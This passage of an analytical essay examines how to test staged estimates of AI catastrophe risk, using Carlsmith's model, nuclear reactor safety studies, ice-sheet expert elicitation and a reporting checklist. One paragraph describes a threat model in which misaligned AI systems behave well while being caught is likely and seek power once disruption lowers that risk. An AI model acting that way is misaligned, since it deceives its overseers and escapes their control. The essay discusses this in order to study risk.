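The other assumption to test is that the values are accurate. A simple way to test it is to shift every stage's probability up or down by the same amount in log-odds. Adding 0.5 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by 1.65, which raises 40% to 52%, 65% to 75% and 95% to 97%. Subtracting 0.5 lowers them to 29%, 53% and 92%. Adding ten percentage points to each stage would be simpler, but it would push the 95% above 100%.

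| Size of error in log-odds | Every stage higher | Every stage lower | Average, if the stages share the error | Average, if their errors are independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 13.1% | 1.5% | 7.3% | 5.0% |
| 1 | 26.0% | 0.3% | 13.2% | 4.8% |

The last two columns assume that each error is equally likely to be upward or downward. If errors at different stages are independent, they mostly cancel and the average stays near 5.1%. If all six stages share the same error, the covariance between the stage probabilities raises the average to 7.3%.

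As in the two-worlds example, each stage that happens shifts the weights, here towards the expert's probabilities having been too low. If all of the first five stages happened, the analyst should be 89% confident that the expert's probabilities were too low, and should expect stage 6 to be more likely than the expert said.

AI forecasters have often erred in the same direction, so the column for shared errors is probably closer to the truth. The size of the error to test should depend on the expert's scores on seed questions. If events she calls 50% likely happen 60% of the time, she is off by 0.4 in log-odds. If events she calls 10% likely happen 20% of the time, she is off by 0.8. An analyst needs about 150 independent resolved forecasts to reliably detect an error of 0.4, so most AI panels couldn't rule out a shared error of 0.5.

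An expert may also be overconfident, giving probabilities too close to 0 and 1. To correct for this, the analyst divides every log-odds by a constant, which pulls the probabilities towards 50%. Dividing Carlsmith's log-odds by 1.5 lowers his total to 4.3%. If his values were instead too close to 50%, multiplying the log-odds by 1.5 would raise it to 5.6%. The effect is small because four of his values are above 50% and two are below, so the changes partly offset each other. His total is much more sensitive to optimism or pessimism at every stage than to overconfidence. Overconfidence would matter far more in a chain where every stage was unlikely.

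An analyst can also change one stage at a time. Adding 0.5 to the log-odds of stage 3 or stage 5 alone raises the total to 6.7%, while adding it to stage 6 alone raises the total only to 5.2%, because stage 6 is already at 95% and has little room to rise. If the analyst can question the experts again about only two stages, stages 3 and 5, both at 40%, are the best candidates.

The tests for dependence and for shared errors overlap. An expert who fails to condition on earlier stages gives later stages values that are too low, which is a shared error. Applying moderate THERP dependence on top of an upward shift of 0.5 brings the total to 18%, but this counts the same error twice if poor conditioning is the only reason to think the values are too low. Reporting the two tests separately is safer.

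### Common causes in reactor studies

Reactor engineers had to deal with dependence in a calculation much like Carlsmith's. They estimated the probability of an accident that had never happened from the probabilities of smaller failures. The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), usually called WASH-1400, was the best-known early attempt. Norman Rasmussen of MIT and Saul Levine, a government official, directed the three-year project.

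NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* did consider common causes, and one of its appendices covers techniques for bounding what it calls common mode failures. For human errors with moderate dependence, the study took the geometric mean of the joint probabilities under independence and complete dependence. Two errors with a 1% chance each have a joint probability of 1 in 10,000 if they are independent and 1 in 100 if they always occur together, so the geometric mean is 1 in 1,000. Applying the same method to Carlsmith's values, with the 40% limit as the complete-dependence case, gives 14%.

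Another case from WASH-1400 shows how much a single shared cause can matter. A technician adjusts three safety instruments using the same test equipment. If he had an independent 1% chance of getting each one wrong, he would get all three wrong one time in a million. But WASH-1400 estimates a 1% chance that he sets up the test equipment wrongly, which would spoil all three adjustments. It also estimates that 90% of the time he would become suspicious when the second instrument also needed changing, and would recheck his equipment. That leaves a 0.1% chance that all three are wrong, a thousand times the independent figure.

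The thousandfold increase is possible only because the individual probabilities are so small. With values like Carlsmith's, the same kind of mistake can change the total by at most a factor of 7.8, unless it makes the stages exclude each other.

The technician's suspicion resembles the response to a warning shot. The THERP handbook's more detailed version separates small errors in the setup from large ones. He would miss a small error one time in ten, but a large one only one time in a thousand because it is so conspicuous. If half of the errors are large, the chance of three wrong instruments falls by about half, to 0.05%. Someone modelling AI risk could likewise separate conspicuous failures from quiet ones, because people are more likely to respond to conspicuous failures.

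WASH-1400 drew heavy criticism, and in 1977 the NRC set up an outside review under the physicist Harold Lewis. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) judged the method sound but found the treatment of common cause failure inadequate. They were certain WASH-1400 had understated its error bands, but could not say by how much. They also could not tell whether its probability of a core melt was too high or too low. The weak treatment of common causes might have made it too low, but WASH-1400 also gave little credit to operators' ability to improvise during an accident and used cautious assumptions borrowed from regulation, which would have made it too high.

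The electricity industry's research institute, EPRI, disagreed about the direction of the error. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argues that the study's results were most likely quite pessimistic, and at worst too optimistic by a factor of less than four. After years of review, the two groups of specialists agreed on most technical issues but not on whether the headline figure was too high. Neither group's argument can be reduced to a single correction for dependence.

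The NRC's history of the episode, *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), criticizes the team for presenting very low accident probabilities in the executive summary with more confidence than the limited data justified. Lewis and colleagues noted that the public and policymakers read this summary far more widely than any other part.

They found the study's account of how accidents unfold more useful than its total. The study had identified small coolant leaks, disturbances in normal operation and human error as important contributors to risk, and they complained that the NRC's research and regulation did not adequately reflect this. Six months after their report, a reactor core at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted when operators' mistakes worsened a small loss of coolant.

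Later reactor studies put much more effort into uncertainty. NUREG-1150, published by the NRC in 1990, used expert panels to obtain probability distributions for the important open questions and simulation to carry them through the whole calculation. According to Lorenz and Fritz, it covered five plants and took several hundred experts multiple years. No study of AI catastrophe has involved comparable effort.

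### Dependence between ice sheets

*Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment* (Bamber et al., 2019) comes closer to a complete example, because the study's organisers both scored the experts and asked them about dependence. It reports that including the dependence raised the estimates by roughly 15%.

In the study described by Kurowicka, Aspinall and Cooke (2024) in *Foundational Aspects for Incorporating Dependencies in Copula-Based Bayesian Networks*, 22 glaciologists each attended one of two workshops in 2018, in the United States or the United Kingdom. They estimated snow accumulation, meltwater run-off and ice discharge into the sea for Greenland, West Antarctica and East Antarctica. They also answered 16 seed questions from their own field, and the organisers used the answers to weight each expert with the Classical Model.

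The experts then estimated, for pairs of quantities, the probability that one would exceed a threshold if the other did, once using the medians as thresholds and once using the 95th percentiles. If Greenland's discharge and run-off were independent, run-off would have a 5% chance of exceeding its 95th percentile when discharge exceeded its own, but the true chance may be much greater. A Gaussian copula would understate such a link, so the organisers chose a form of dependence to fit each expert's answers.

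The 15% doesn't show how large the correction for a staged estimate should be, because contributions to sea level add up while stage probabilities multiply. A positive covariance between probabilities raises the average of their product. In a sum, correlation leaves the average unchanged but makes very high and very low totals more common. If three ice sheets are each expected to add 20 cm, with bell-shaped uncertainty and a standard deviation of 10 cm, the expected total is 60 cm however they are related. The level that the total has a 5% chance of exceeding is 88 cm if they are independent and 100 cm if each pair has a correlation of 0.5, an increase of about 13%.

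The higher extremes mattered for policy. In the experts' combined judgment, global sea level had more than a 5% chance of rising by over 2 metres by 2100. A 2-metre rise is more than twice the upper value that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change gave in 2013.

### What carries over to AI

An AI study could handle a shared cause the way the ice-sheet study did. Its organisers specified two paths for global temperature and asked about the ice under each one. The glaciologists therefore did not have to guess how strongly the climate responds to emissions, a question outside their speciality that would have affected all their answers. An AI panel could judge the later stages twice, once assuming companies can build APS systems by 2035 and once assuming they can't until 2060. Political scientists could then estimate how governments would respond without having to forecast AI progress.

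The organisers also kept each expert's answers together and calculated the total both with and without dependence. They had to limit the number of questions, so they asked about links between ice sheets only for discharge, and only for the warmer path in 2100. An AI study will probably also have to limit its questions about dependence to the few pairs of stages that matter most.

There are no data on the last stages of an AI catastrophe comparable to a reactor's records of failed valves or to the measurements of real ice that supplied the glaciologists' seed questions.

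Unlike valves, AI systems may also react to one another's failures. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* describes systems that behave well for a long time after deployment because seeking power openly would be too risky. If other misaligned systems cause enough disruption, the risk of being caught may fall, and systems that had seemed safe may begin to seek power too. One failure would then cause others, and a long record of good behaviour would be weak evidence that failures are independent.

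Carlsmith expects a backlash after a disaster, which resembles the human adaptability that Lewis and colleagues thought WASH-1400 had neglected. He notes that nuclear accidents led countries such as the United States to use less nuclear power. But he doubts that such corrections would work if AI capabilities grew very fast, because there would be less time to learn from each failure. The speed of progress could therefore change both the probability of a stage and whether its dependence on the previous stage is positive or negative.

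The bounding approach transfers best. Lewis and colleagues recommended that analysts with inadequate data still map out the sequences of events, but state the limits of their knowledge and not feel pressed to quantify beyond giving bounds. The THERP handbook treats a suspiciously low joint probability as a reason to question the individual estimates, the assumed level of dependence, or both. Thorstad's total of 0.00002% for Carlsmith's path is low enough to prompt such a check. He may have good reasons for it, but an interviewer should ask him whether he would keep his 0.5% for stage 5 if stage 3 had turned out to be true.

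### Reporting a range instead of a single probability

*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), proposes reporting two measures beside the probability rather than reducing such uncertainty to one number. Belief is the strength of the evidence that something will happen. Plausibility is one minus the strength of the evidence that it won't. The gap between them represents ignorance.

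Lohn's example is a die with three visible sides, one marked with a star and two blank, and three sides nobody has seen. The Belief that a roll will show a star is 1/6, because only one side definitely has a star. The Plausibility is 4/6, because all three hidden sides might have stars too. Someone who considered only the visible sides would estimate the probability at 1/3.

For AI risk, an expert would divide 100% between evidence for catastrophe, evidence against it and ignorance. Lohn calculates the probability from the first two:

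probability = evidence for / (evidence for + evidence against).

An expert who assigns 25% to evidence for catastrophe, 75% to evidence against it and nothing to ignorance has a probability of 25%. So does one who assigns 0.1% for, 0.3% against and 99.6% to ignorance. The first thinks she knows the odds, while the second thinks almost anything could happen. A funder might reasonably pay for safeguards in the first case and research in the second, but couldn't tell the two cases apart from the 25% alone. Lohn also points out that a worried expert and a sceptic could agree on the evidence for catastrophe and disagree only about the evidence against it.

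But the extra numbers require extra choices, such as how to treat ignorance. Lohn's formula ignores it. If an analyst instead split it equally between catastrophe and safety, the second expert's probability would be about 50%.

Combining experts' estimates is harder still. If one expert is 15% certain of a catastrophe and another is 20% certain, the result depends on how the analyst treats the remaining 85% and 80%, and on which of two standard rules the analyst uses to combine the estimates.

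| Treatment of the remainder | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ignorance | Dempster's or Yager's | 32% | 100% |
| All evidence against catastrophe | Dempster's | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| All evidence against catastrophe | Yager's | 3% | 32% |

When experts disagree, Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance, while Dempster's rule spreads it over the other outcomes. Both rules treat the experts as independent sources of evidence, so the combined figure can be higher or lower than either expert's own. Most people who estimate AI risk have read the same papers, so these rules would count the same evidence more than once. Lohn suggests logarithmic pooling for experts who share evidence. He acknowledges that the choice of rule is an important shortcoming, that Belief and Plausibility are not always lower and upper bounds on the probability, and that people have less practice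 judging them than probabilities.

A simpler range uses only ordinary probability. The expert gives the lowest and highest conditional probability she finds reasonable for each stage, and the analyst multiplies all the low values together, then all the high values. Because every value is conditional, this needs no assumption about dependence. If her low and high values are 0.5 below and above Carlsmith's in log-odds, the range is 1.5% to 13.1%. The analyst should explain that the total reaches either end only if the estimates for every stage are wrong in the same direction. That is quite likely if the errors have a common source and very unlikely otherwise.

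Whether a range helps depends on the decision. Suppose a regulator will restrict a technology if the risk exceeds 1%. The whole range from 1.5% to 13.1% is above that threshold, so a more precise estimate within it wouldn't change the decision. If the threshold is 10%, the range lies on both sides of it. Better information would then be valuable, but the regulator still has to decide what to do in the meantime. A regulator who acted on the upper end would restrict almost anything that nobody has shown to be safe, and one who acted on the lower end would ignore almost any new danger. The shared-error test's average of 7.3% is below the 10% threshold, so it gives the regulator an answer, which is a good reason to publish it with the range.

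Another option is to sort AI risks into broad bands of likelihood instead of giving precise probabilities, a proposal described in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025). Carlsmith's estimate would stay within a band from 1% to 10% under low or moderate THERP dependence, which fairly reflects how little such adjustments matter. Someone still has to decide how to treat values near the edge of a band, and multiplying several bands together gives a very wide one.

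Touzet and colleagues also describe a series of levels for reporting uncertainty, from naming a hazard, through worst cases and single best estimates, to a set of curves that shows how far experts or data sources disagree. The highest level would show a separate distribution for each of Carlsmith's reviewers. Readers could then see that the total of 11% came mostly from two reviewers far above it, rather than from nine near it.

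### A reporting checklist

Anyone publishing a staged estimate can make it much easier to check by including the following:

1. The exact wording of every question, with its deadline and the earlier stages that experts had to assume.
2. Each expert's full row of answers, the product of that row, and the expert's direct answer for the whole path.
3. The rule for combining experts, and the total under at least one other rule.
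4. Any evidence that the experts conditioned, such as their answers with and without the earlier stages. If there is none, the bounds and the totals for two levels of dependence.
5. The shared causes that the experts considered, and the total with each one present and absent.
6. The total after moving every stage up and down together, with the reason for the size of the shift.
7. The probability of catastrophe by routes that skip a stage, kept separate from the product.
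8. For any range, what its ends mean, and which single probability the analyst would use if a decision could not wait.
9. A list of the corrections already in the total, so that nobody applies them a second time.
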